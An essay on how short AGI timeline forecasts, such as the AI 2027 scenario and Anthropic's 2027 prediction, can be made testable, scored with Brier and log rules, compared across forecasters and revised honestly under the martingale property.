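# Holding short AGI timeline forecasts to account when they are hedged and revised

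## What a short-timeline claim says and what would make it testable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters roughly agree on this but set the exact threshold differently, so each forecast needs its own definition. A timeline forecast predicts when an AI milestone will arrive, usually as probabilities over dates. People call a timeline short when a good share of that probability falls within the next few years. By early 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

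It is hard to hold anyone to a forecast of this kind. Suppose a forecaster says there is "a substantial chance of AGI by 2027", and 2027 ends without it. Critics call the forecast wrong, and the forecaster replies, correctly, that the claim was only that AGI might arrive. But if AGI had arrived, the same forecaster could have taken credit for predicting it. "Substantial chance" is a hedge, meaning any wording or condition that leaves a forecast compatible with more than one outcome. Hedging is not a fault in itself, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive. "30%" is also a hedge, but it gives other people something to check.

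The best-known short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an almost month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people during 2027. The team published it in April 2025 and tried to make it concrete enough that readers could judge years later who had been right. As of December 2026, the year in the title has not begun, and the team has already moved its dates more than once.

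### One forecast, several dates

Much of the trouble comes from reducing a spread of probabilities to a single year. Here is an invented forecast, dated the end of 2025.

| Year in which AGI arrives | Probability | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

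The modal year is the single year that the forecaster thinks most likely, which here is 2027. (The last row has a higher probability, but it covers every year after 2030 as well as the possibility that AGI never arrives.) The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The running total is 45% at the end of 2028 and 55% at the end of 2029, so the median falls around the middle of 2029. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 30%, so the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by then. This is consistent with 2027 being the mode, because the mode only has to be more likely than any other single year, and 2027 is with a probability of 20%.

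A newspaper could run any of these headlines about the table:

- "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027, says forecaster"
- "Forecaster gives even odds of AGI by mid-2029"
- "AGI will probably not be here by the end of 2027, says forecaster"

These statements are all true, even though the first and last sound like opposites. A forecaster could lead with the first in 2025 and fall back on the last in 2028 without lying.

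Real forecasts have much the same lopsided shape. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood all this would sum it up as having no idea when such AI will arrive. He accepts that this summary undersells the forecast but thinks it is better than "4 years", which he expects nearly everyone would hear as three to five. The summary undersells the forecast by quite a lot, because a 27% chance within about three years is a strong claim that plenty of people would dispute.

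Confusing the mode with the median can also make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. If a reporter quotes the mode of the invented forecast one month and its median the next, readers will think the forecast has moved from 2027 to 2029. Something similar happened to the AI 2027 team. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer figures of a different kind. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians, or its new mode, very prominently. The team's dates had moved later, but by less than the comparison suggested.

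### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

People who try to grade old forecasts keep running into the same obstacles. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found few, because forecasters had often worded them too loosely to judge and had rarely put numbers on their confidence. Even for the precise ones, the information needed to check them could be hard to find. Researchers who measure accuracy generally ask for a clearly described event and a numerical probability, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, and most published forecasts are vague on both. For AGI dates the full list is somewhat longer:

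1. a defined event
2. a date
3. a number
4. any conditions, stated in advance
5. a judge
6. a record that nobody can quietly edit

The event is the hardest of these to specify. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, written for people drafting forecasting questions, describes a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the future could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. "Will there be AGI?" also fails, and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people writing technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

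Differences in what counts as AGI can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in circulation. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. A casual reader might take these two milestones for the same thing, yet the dates are 69 years apart. A forecaster must also say whether the prediction is about when such a system first exists, perhaps inside one company, when it is widely used, or when it visibly affects society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

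*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) starts from the rule that a system can pass a definition of AGI only if it could also fail it. A claim that a system is "better than a human" has to specify which human and at which tasks. The threshold has to be fixed before the results come in, and any later change should apply only to results not yet known. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it suggests how a speaker who has not picked a definition beforehand could pick one to fit the results.

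Ord is more relaxed about this. In the Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered it, but "inside the cloud" is a useful idea when they are at the bottom planning the route. That seems right for planning, but it doesn't help much with accountability, because disputes about whether a forecast came true are likely to be about borderline cases. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that frontier AI was already AGI. By that definition, every forecast of AGI by 2027 has already come true.

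Forecasters can choose a more precisely defined event than "AGI". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is far better than "AGI", although a company is unlikely to face that exact choice, and outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer. A more precise definition can also shift the forecast. Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues argue that the resulting targets are narrower and therefore easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

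Dates can be ambiguous too, since "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. In the invented forecast, the probability is 10% on the first reading and 30% on the second.

The claim needs a numerical probability because people interpret words differently. Friedman's *Value of precision* recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, then sent President Kennedy a report saying the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. A forecast without a number also can't be graded afterwards, and *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes Tetlock as saying that "fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong".

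A forecast can legitimately have conditions if the forecaster states them in advance. The AI 2027 team labels the forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, such a forecast is void and should not be scored as right or wrong. A forecaster who mentions the condition only after the date has passed is using it to avoid being marked wrong. Even a condition stated in advance needs its own test, because people will disagree about whether a delay was deliberate or happened because the work was difficult.

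A testable claim also needs an independent judge and a record of changes. A company that declares its own system to be AGI is judging its own work, and so is a forecaster who decides alone whether the milestone has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone proposing a definition should disclose who certifies the result, who profits from it and who may change the rules. The record matters because forecasters can't be held to a forecast they can silently reword, though changes are fine if they are dated. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the AI 2027 website, dated 22 November 2025, saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat longer. Readers can see what the page contained before and weigh the clarification accordingly.

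Of the six items, "a substantial chance of AGI by 2027" includes only a date, and the date is ambiguous. The claim doesn't define AGI. "Substantial" could mean 10% to someone thinking about catastrophe and 50% to someone thinking about investments. No conditions are stated, so the speaker could add some later, and no judge is named. Whether there is a stable record depends on where the speaker made the claim.

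Other people can sometimes repair a claim like this. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, tried late in 2025 to turn this into something that could fail. For the event he proposed that AI could virtually fully automate three kinds of work: AI research and development, remote scientific research in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. For the date he took the start of July 2027. If AI systems obviously did not seem capable of "any of these" by then, he would count the prediction as clearly false. (Even this wording has a crack in it: must all three abilities be missing, or is one enough?)

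Greenblatt had more trouble working out what probability Anthropic gave its prediction. He thought "we expect" suggested more than 50%, while "could" suggested a substantial chance, which he tentatively put above 25%. He settled on about 50% as a working assumption. He also concluded that staff at AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI research had been automated, but that the public might have to wait if the strongest systems stayed in-house. He was not neutral, since he gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and he invited corrections in case he had misread it. Unless Anthropic accepts his interpretation, it can still answer that he tested a claim it never made.

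### Probability, revision and presentation

Even when a claim meets all six requirements, its author can be praised or blamed for more than one thing. Arguments about AGI dates often make no progress because the two sides are judging different things.

A short-timeline forecast can be judged on its probability and on how the forecaster revised it. A probability such as 30% by the end of 2027 should have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. Whether AGI arrives by then is relevant, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability in the middle of the range. If the date moved, the revision should have been a response to evidence, with the definition of AGI and the forecast's conditions left unchanged. These are separate judgments, because a forecaster can revise a poor estimate honestly, or start with a good one and then keep redefining AGI to avoid being wrong.

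The last is how the forecaster presented the forecast to the public, which may deserve criticism even if the numbers are sound. AI 2027 is a fair test case. The lead author's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which a team member wrote at the time. The scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still his modal year, and because "it would be annoying to change". A team member quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* gave similar reasons, adding that 2027 seemed roughly as justified as 2028, and sympathised with the worry that the team would lose credibility if superhuman coders failed to appear by 2027. According to the same post, the trade-off is that confident, precise forecasts get attention and move people to act but can turn out false, whereas stressing the uncertainty protects the forecaster's credibility when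 parts of the story fail.

The team can reasonably answer that a scenario has to be specific and that anything specific is unlikely. In episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland, another author, explained that they had tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they did not expect to be right. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would end up with the particular goals they have in the story. A reader who understands this will not treat the scenario as a promise, but most people take a year in a title as, in the words of the Forethought essay, "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

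So even if the title misled people, that does not show the probability was wrong, and the team cannot answer the complaint about the title by pointing to the median. To judge the presentation, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027, one would need to know how prominently the median appeared, what the team told journalists, and how quickly they corrected those who got it wrong.

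## What one outcome can show about a stated probability

Suppose a forecaster meets every requirement for a testable claim and puts the chance of AGI by the end of some year at 40%. The year ends without AGI. This doesn't contradict the forecast, which gave that outcome a 60% chance, but AGI's arrival wouldn't have contradicted it either. If neither outcome can refute the claim, the careful definition and the independent judge seem to serve no purpose.

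Philosophers and statisticians studied this problem long before anyone forecast AGI, mostly in work on coins and gases. They found ways to test many probability claims, but none that can refute a single forecast of 40%. One outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another, though it is often weaker evidence than people expect.

### Why one event cannot refute a 40% forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific claim has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. But Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that probability hypotheses "do not rule out anything observable". If a coin comes up heads a thousand times in a row, everyone will stop believing that it is fair. Yet the run doesn't logically refute that belief, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of producing it, and anyone who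 tosses a fair coin for long enough should expect such a run eventually. More runs of heads wouldn't refute it either, since a stubborn believer can count them all as one even rarer run.

Physicists routinely test probabilities, so Popper proposed a rule of method. Scientists should decide to neglect extreme improbabilities and should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. For example, the molecules of a gas could all drift into one part of a container by chance. A physicist who saw this once could not repeat it, and so could not rule out a mistake in the observation. If it kept happening, the physicist should reject the probability estimate. Forecasts of AGI's first arrival can't be tested this way because the event can't be repeated.

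The idea of neglecting very small probabilities is much older than Popper. Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French scholar Augustin Cournot, is that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Jacob Bernoulli used the idea in 1713 to connect probabilities with frequencies, according to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024). Cournot seems to have been the first to add that probability theory has empirical meaning only because it rules such events out, as *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) recounts.

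The event has to be singled out in advance because improbable things happen constantly, such as somebody winning the lottery. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) explains that the principle also needs a limit on the number of events and attempts, because with enough of either, something improbable becomes likely. A pundit who makes fifty unrelated predictions, each with a 1% chance, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one right and can then advertise it. A critic who searches a forecaster's record for the most embarrassing miss makes the same mistake.

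Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, tried to turn the principle into an exact test in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971), which Popper later called "a most important contribution". Roughly, his test rejects a hypothesis if the result lies in a region with a small total probability, where every result is also far less probable than the most likely one. The second condition is needed because even the most likely result can be improbable. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly 500,000 heads is only about 0.0008, so a rule that rejected a hypothesis after any improbable result would reject fairness even then. Gillies's test rejects fairness after 600,000 heads but not after exactly 500,000, the most likely result.

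Neither repair helps with a single event forecast at 40%. The two outcomes have probabilities of 40% and 60%, neither of which is small, and the less likely one is still two-thirds as probable as the other. One outcome can count more heavily against a forecaster who says 5%. If the event happens, the forecast had given it a one-in-twenty chance, which many scientists use as their threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, though Cournot had much smaller numbers in mind.

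A stated probability of 40% can be tested when it applies to many events. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, notes that Cournot's principle gives no direct meaning to a probability of 40%, but that a theory which gives 40% to each of many independent events makes near-certain predictions about the whole series. For 1,000 such events, the probability that between 350 and 450 happen is about 99.9%. If only 200 happen, that is strong evidence against the theory.

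### Comparing two forecasters

One outcome is more useful when there is a rival forecast. Say forecaster A gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date and forecaster B gives it 5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it. If AGI arrives by then, the ratio is 40/5, so the evidence favours A by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95/60, so the evidence favours B by only about 1.6 to 1.

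This is fair to B, even though B said AGI almost certainly wouldn't arrive and turned out to be right, because A also thought it probably wouldn't. The two forecasters barely disagreed about that outcome, though they disagreed strongly about the other one, in which AGI arrived.

The ratio measures only what the new evidence adds. To judge which forecaster is better, people have to multiply it by the odds they gave beforehand. Someone who began by trusting B over A by 3 to 1 would move to nearly 5 to 1 if AGI did not arrive, and to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A if it did. Two people who start far apart can therefore both update correctly on the same outcome and still disagree about who is the better forecaster.

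The dispute over Anthropic's prediction involves similar numbers. Greenblatt read the prediction as giving about a 50% chance, and his own estimate was about 6%. If his reading is fair, the outcome would favour Anthropic's forecast by about 8 to 1 if powerful AI arrives by his deadline, and his own by about 1.9 to 1 if it doesn't. Neither outcome would show that 50% or 6% was the correct probability.

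### Scores and why they reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under both rules, a lower score is better.

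| Outcome | A's Brier score (40%) | B's Brier score (5%) | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the date | 0.36 | 0.9025 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| AGI does not arrive by the date | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The gap between the two log scores is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so if AGI arrives, the gap is ln 8, or 2.08. The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. If B had said 0.1% and been wrong, the Brier score would have risen only from about 0.90 to 1.00, while the log score would have more than doubled, to 6.9. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad log score.

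Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% has an expected score of 0.24 if they report 40% and 0.33 if they report 10%.

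Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed 40% would expect a score of 0.48 from reporting 40% and a better score of 0.40 from reporting 0%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest only if they care about their expected score. A company head who wants investment, or a campaigner who wants attention, may accept a bad Brier score several years from now. An honest probability can also hide the reasoning behind it. A forecaster who gives equal weight to an argument for a 5% chance and an argument for a 75% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 40%, although neither argument supports that figure.

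One score settles little, but a series of them can settle more. Suppose A gives a 40% probability to each of a series of independent events and B gives 5%. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then moves in A's favour by an average of 0.56 per event if A is right, and in B's favour by an average of 0.33 if B is right. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3.0, which the evidence reaches on average after about five events if A is right and nine if B is right. Luck matters a lot in series this short. If the first two events happened, A would be ahead by 64 to 1, while B would need the first seven not to happen to get past 20 to 1.

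The five to nine events have to be independent, and successive AGI dates aren't. The earlier invented forecast put AGI at 30% by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. If 2029 ended without AGI, a critic might count three failures and multiply their chances, 70%, 55% and 45%, to get 17%. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, it can't have arrived by the end of 2027 or 2028 either, so the forecaster gave all three failures together a 45% chance. The evidence would therefore favor a rival who was certain that AGI would not arrive before 2030 by 2.2 to 1, rather than the 5.8 to 1 the critic would calculate.

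### Calibration and how to fake it

Someone who has made many forecasts can be graded without comparison to another forecaster. They are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 40% of the events they gave a 40% chance happen. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, uses calibration to test a whole system of forecasts, while accepting that no observation could falsify a single probability strictly between 0 and 1.

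The simplest version of the test, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency, is too easy to pass. If a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, someone who says 50% before every toss will pass despite missing the pattern. Dawid therefore also requires calibration on subsets of the forecasts, such as all the tosses that follow a head. The tester may choose a subset by any rule that a computer could follow, provided the rule uses only earlier results to pick each case. Forecasters who follow fixed computable procedures and pass this stricter test must eventually give nearly the same probabilities as one another. Dawid admits that a definitive verdict typically takes an infinite number of observations.

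Calibration also doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. Suppose 40% of a set of milestones are reached. One forecaster gives every milestone a 40% chance. Another gives half of them an 80% chance and the rest 0%, and the milestones in each group are reached at those rates. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.24 and the second has 0.08, where lower is better.

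Forecasters can fake calibration. Suppose someone has given 40% to ten events and only one has happened. By also giving 40% to five events that are practically certain, the forecaster can finish with six out of fifteen, which is exactly 40%. The record looks perfectly calibrated because the forecaster deliberately understated five probabilities. A proper scoring rule would penalize this, since each of the five adds 0.36 to the total Brier score, when an honest forecast would have added almost nothing.

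Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. One method is to keep a tally for each probability on a grid, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and up. If events at one of these probabilities have happened exactly as often as forecast, the forecaster uses that probability. Otherwise there must be two neighbours, perhaps 40% and 41%, where events have happened too often at the lower and too rarely at the higher. The forecaster picks between them at random, with weights that make the errors tend to cancel out. The choice has to be random because an opponent who knew each forecast in advance could prevent any non-random method from becoming calibrated, by making the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and preventing it otherwise.

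Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) extended the result well beyond calibration. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and that someone who knew the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, however the world worked. Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass such a test 95% of the time by randomising. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. For every way nature could generate events, a forecaster could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that a single randomised strategy does as well whichever way nature generates events.

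These theorems assume that the tester looks at one forecaster at a time, sees only the forecasts and the outcomes, and places no limits on how the world might work. Foster and Vohra's forecaster also learns each result before making the next forecast, over a very long series. Nobody forecasting AGI gets feedback like that, so this trick is not much of a threat. The simpler, practical worry is that people choose which questions go into their record.

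Comparing rival forecasters avoids much of the problem. Shafer imagines a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, never risking more than that unit. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the sceptic has at most a 1-in-20 chance of multiplying the money by 20 or more. If the sceptic bets according to a rival's probabilities, the final sum equals the likelihood ratio of the rival to the forecaster. An ignorant rival, even one who randomises, therefore has at most a 1-in-20 chance of finishing 20 to 1 ahead of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In 2026 Shafer recommended such imaginary bets as a general way to test forecasters, partly because the sceptic must bet before seeing the result.

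Comparing two forecasters doesn't show whether the better one is any good, because both may be ignorant and one must still score better. The comparison also requires a rival who has given numbers for the same events, which many critics of short timelines have never done.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

All these methods need outcomes, which some AI forecasts may never have. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do, or to a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly can for asteroids. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such model. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely.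 In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust about very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. A tester would need roughly a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

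That statistical argument doesn't carry over to a 40% chance of AGI. When one forecaster gives events a 40% chance and another gives them 5%, five to nine independent events are usually enough to show which forecaster is more accurate. No one could score an extinction forecast that came true, but people can score a forecast of AGI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting AI milestones is more feasible than forecasting extinction, and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others.

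Other parts of their argument do apply. The arrival of AGI has no close precedent either, so forecasters have to choose which trends to extend and how far. Definitions are also a problem. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Milestones that are easy to judge may not be the ones that matter, and a good record of forecasting AI's exam results is weak evidence of skill at predicting when AI will replace most workers.

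The usual reply is that decisions need a probability anyway. A government that ignores the possibility of AGI by some date is acting as if the chance were too low to matter, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Writing it down at least lets other people argue with it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about probability when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

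The reply is right, but it justifies less precision than forecasters often offer. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 if AGI arrived by some date. The precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 2%, and A and B both put it above that. If the loss were only 10, the threshold would be 10%, and the decision would depend on which of them was right. So a policymaker often needs to know only whether the probability is above a threshold. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that policymakers can also handle uncertainty with tools other than asking experts for probabilities.

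Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when a policy places a heavy burden on people and restricts what they may do. They think a government should be able to explain the probability to the people who bear that burden, and "a good forecaster believes it" isn't an explanation. That objection applies to forecasts of AGI dates as much as to forecasts of extinction, and no scoring rule resolves it.

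### Forecasts with conditions

Suppose A's 40% forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down before the date, a condition like the AI 2027 team's. If somebody does, the forecast is void.

This follows from the definition of a conditional probability, which is the probability that the condition holds and the event happens, divided by the probability that the condition holds. If A gives an 80% chance to no slowdown, and a 32% chance to no slowdown followed by AGI, the probability of AGI given no slowdown is 32/80, or 40%. If a slowdown happens, the 40% doesn't apply, much as a bet is called off and everyone gets their money back. The outcome then can't show whether the 40% was right or wrong.

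A forecaster can abuse a conditional forecast by attaching a condition that will probably fail, which would leave the forecast unscored. One remedy is to ask for a probability for the condition as well, because that can always be scored. If A had put the chance of no slowdown at 90% and a slowdown came, A would get a poor Brier score of 0.81 for that part.

A subtler problem is that people may slow AI down because AGI is close. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on course to reach AGI by the forecast date, and that governments intervene half the time when it is and never when it isn't. If nobody could intervene, the chance of AGI would be 50%. But a forecast of that chance can be scored only when governments stay out, which happens in 75% of cases. AGI arrives in 25% of all cases, which is a third of those that can be scored. Over many such forecasts, a forecaster who correctly said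 50%, meaning "if nobody interfered", would look overconfident. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean the chance of AGI if people were prevented from slowing AI down, or the chance given that nobody does slow it down.

Intermediate milestones restore part of the test, because their dates may pass before the condition fails. Suppose A and B also forecast whether the Automated Coder, the AI 2027 team's milestone for software engineering, will arrive by a date a year before the AGI deadline. These invented numbers produce their overall forecasts of 40% and 5%:

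| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the Automated Coder by its date | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by the deadline if it arrives by then | 76% | 32% |
| Chance of AGI by the deadline if it does not | 4% | 2% |

The evidence favours A by 5 to 1 if the Automated Coder arrives on time, and B by 1.8 to 1 if it doesn't. A has also committed in advance to moving to 76% or 4%, so other people can check A's next revision against those figures.

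The milestone can change which forecaster the evidence favours. On the AGI forecasts alone, a deadline that passes without AGI favours B by about 1.6 to 1. But if the Automated Coder arrives on time and AGI still misses the deadline, the evidence favours A by nearly 1.8 to 1. A gave this combination a 12% chance (50% × 24%), and B gave it 6.8% (10% × 68%). A comes out ahead despite being too optimistic about the step to AGI, because B badly underrated the chance that the Automated Coder would arrive on time.

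A milestone can help show which forecaster to trust only if they gave it different probabilities. If both had given the Automated Coder 90%, its arrival would not have favored either forecaster, and their whole dispute would be about the step from there to AGI. When they do disagree about the milestone, a later slowdown does not change the result. If governments intervened after the Automated Coder's date, the conditional AGI forecasts would be void, but the likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 or 1.8 to 1 would still hold.

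## What an honest series of revisions looks like

In the last invented example, forecaster A gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline. A would raise that to 76% if the Automated Coder arrived on time and lower it to 4% if it didn't, so A already knew the 40% would change. There is nothing wrong with that, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. Revising predictably is a fault, but "predictably" has a narrower meaning here than usual.

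### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

A thought the Automated Coder was as likely as not to arrive on time. The average of A's two possible future forecasts was therefore half of 76% plus half of 4%, which is 40%. Bayes' rule guarantees this match:

1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of AGI once some evidence is in. It is the probability the forecaster had given to AGI and that evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. A had given 38% to the Automated Coder arriving on time with AGI following, and 50% to the Automated Coder arriving on time, so the new probability is 38/50, or 76%.
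2. To average the possible new probabilities, multiply each by the chance of the evidence that would lead to it. This undoes the division. It gives back 38% for AGI with the Automated Coder on time, and 2% for AGI without it.
3. Add them up. AGI can only arrive in one of those two ways, so the total is the original 40%.

The same steps work for any number of possible pieces of evidence. They lead to the martingale property, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If A's forecast is 40% now but A expects it to average 50% next year, A already has reason to think AGI is more likely than 40% and should say so now.

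A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, though people often mistake this rule for a stricter one that forbids it. Forecaster B, for example, gave AGI 5%, and would move to 32% if the Automated Coder arrived on time and to 2% if it didn't. Since B thought there was a 90% chance that it wouldn't, B could be 90% sure that the next revision would be downward. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 5%, because a 10% chance of a 27-point rise balances a 90% chance of a 3-point fall.

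Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, made the same point in an essay on predictable updating about AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. He also describes a boat trip whose passenger can honestly expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passenger. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger's chance of dying is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% after a mile, when no sign appears.

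The martingale property limits how far a forecast is likely to move. Carlsmith says nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. B, who is now at 5%, should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 50%. If B thought there was a 20% chance of reaching 50%, those cases alone would contribute 10 percentage points to the average of B's possible future forecasts, which should equal 5%.

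Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then. These implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems existed. When he imagined facing such a machine, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he concluded that the 5% was too low. He recommends that forecasters "just say 'oops'" rather than defend old numbers for the sake of consistency.

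His diagnosis works only if the later judgment deserves trust. As he says, people with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. AGI forecasters usually have more evidence later, so they have some reason to follow the rule. A forecaster who privately expects their probability of AGI by 2030 to be lower in the future, on average, should lower it today.

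### How a median can slide honestly

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of getting through five years without it is 0.87⁵, or just under 50%, so the median is about five years away. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 13% and the median is still about five years away. The forecaster therefore says 2030 in 2025, 2031 in 2026, and 2032 in 2027. Their estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed, even though they seem to keep postponing the date.

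The forecaster should even expect the median to move later. There is an 87% chance that it moves a year later and a 13% chance that AGI arrives and moves it four years earlier, from the fifth year to the first, so on average it moves later by about four months a year. This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to probabilities and average dates but not to medians. The average date starts 7.7 years away and has an 87% chance of moving one year later and a 13% chance of moving 6.7 years earlier, so its expected change is zero.

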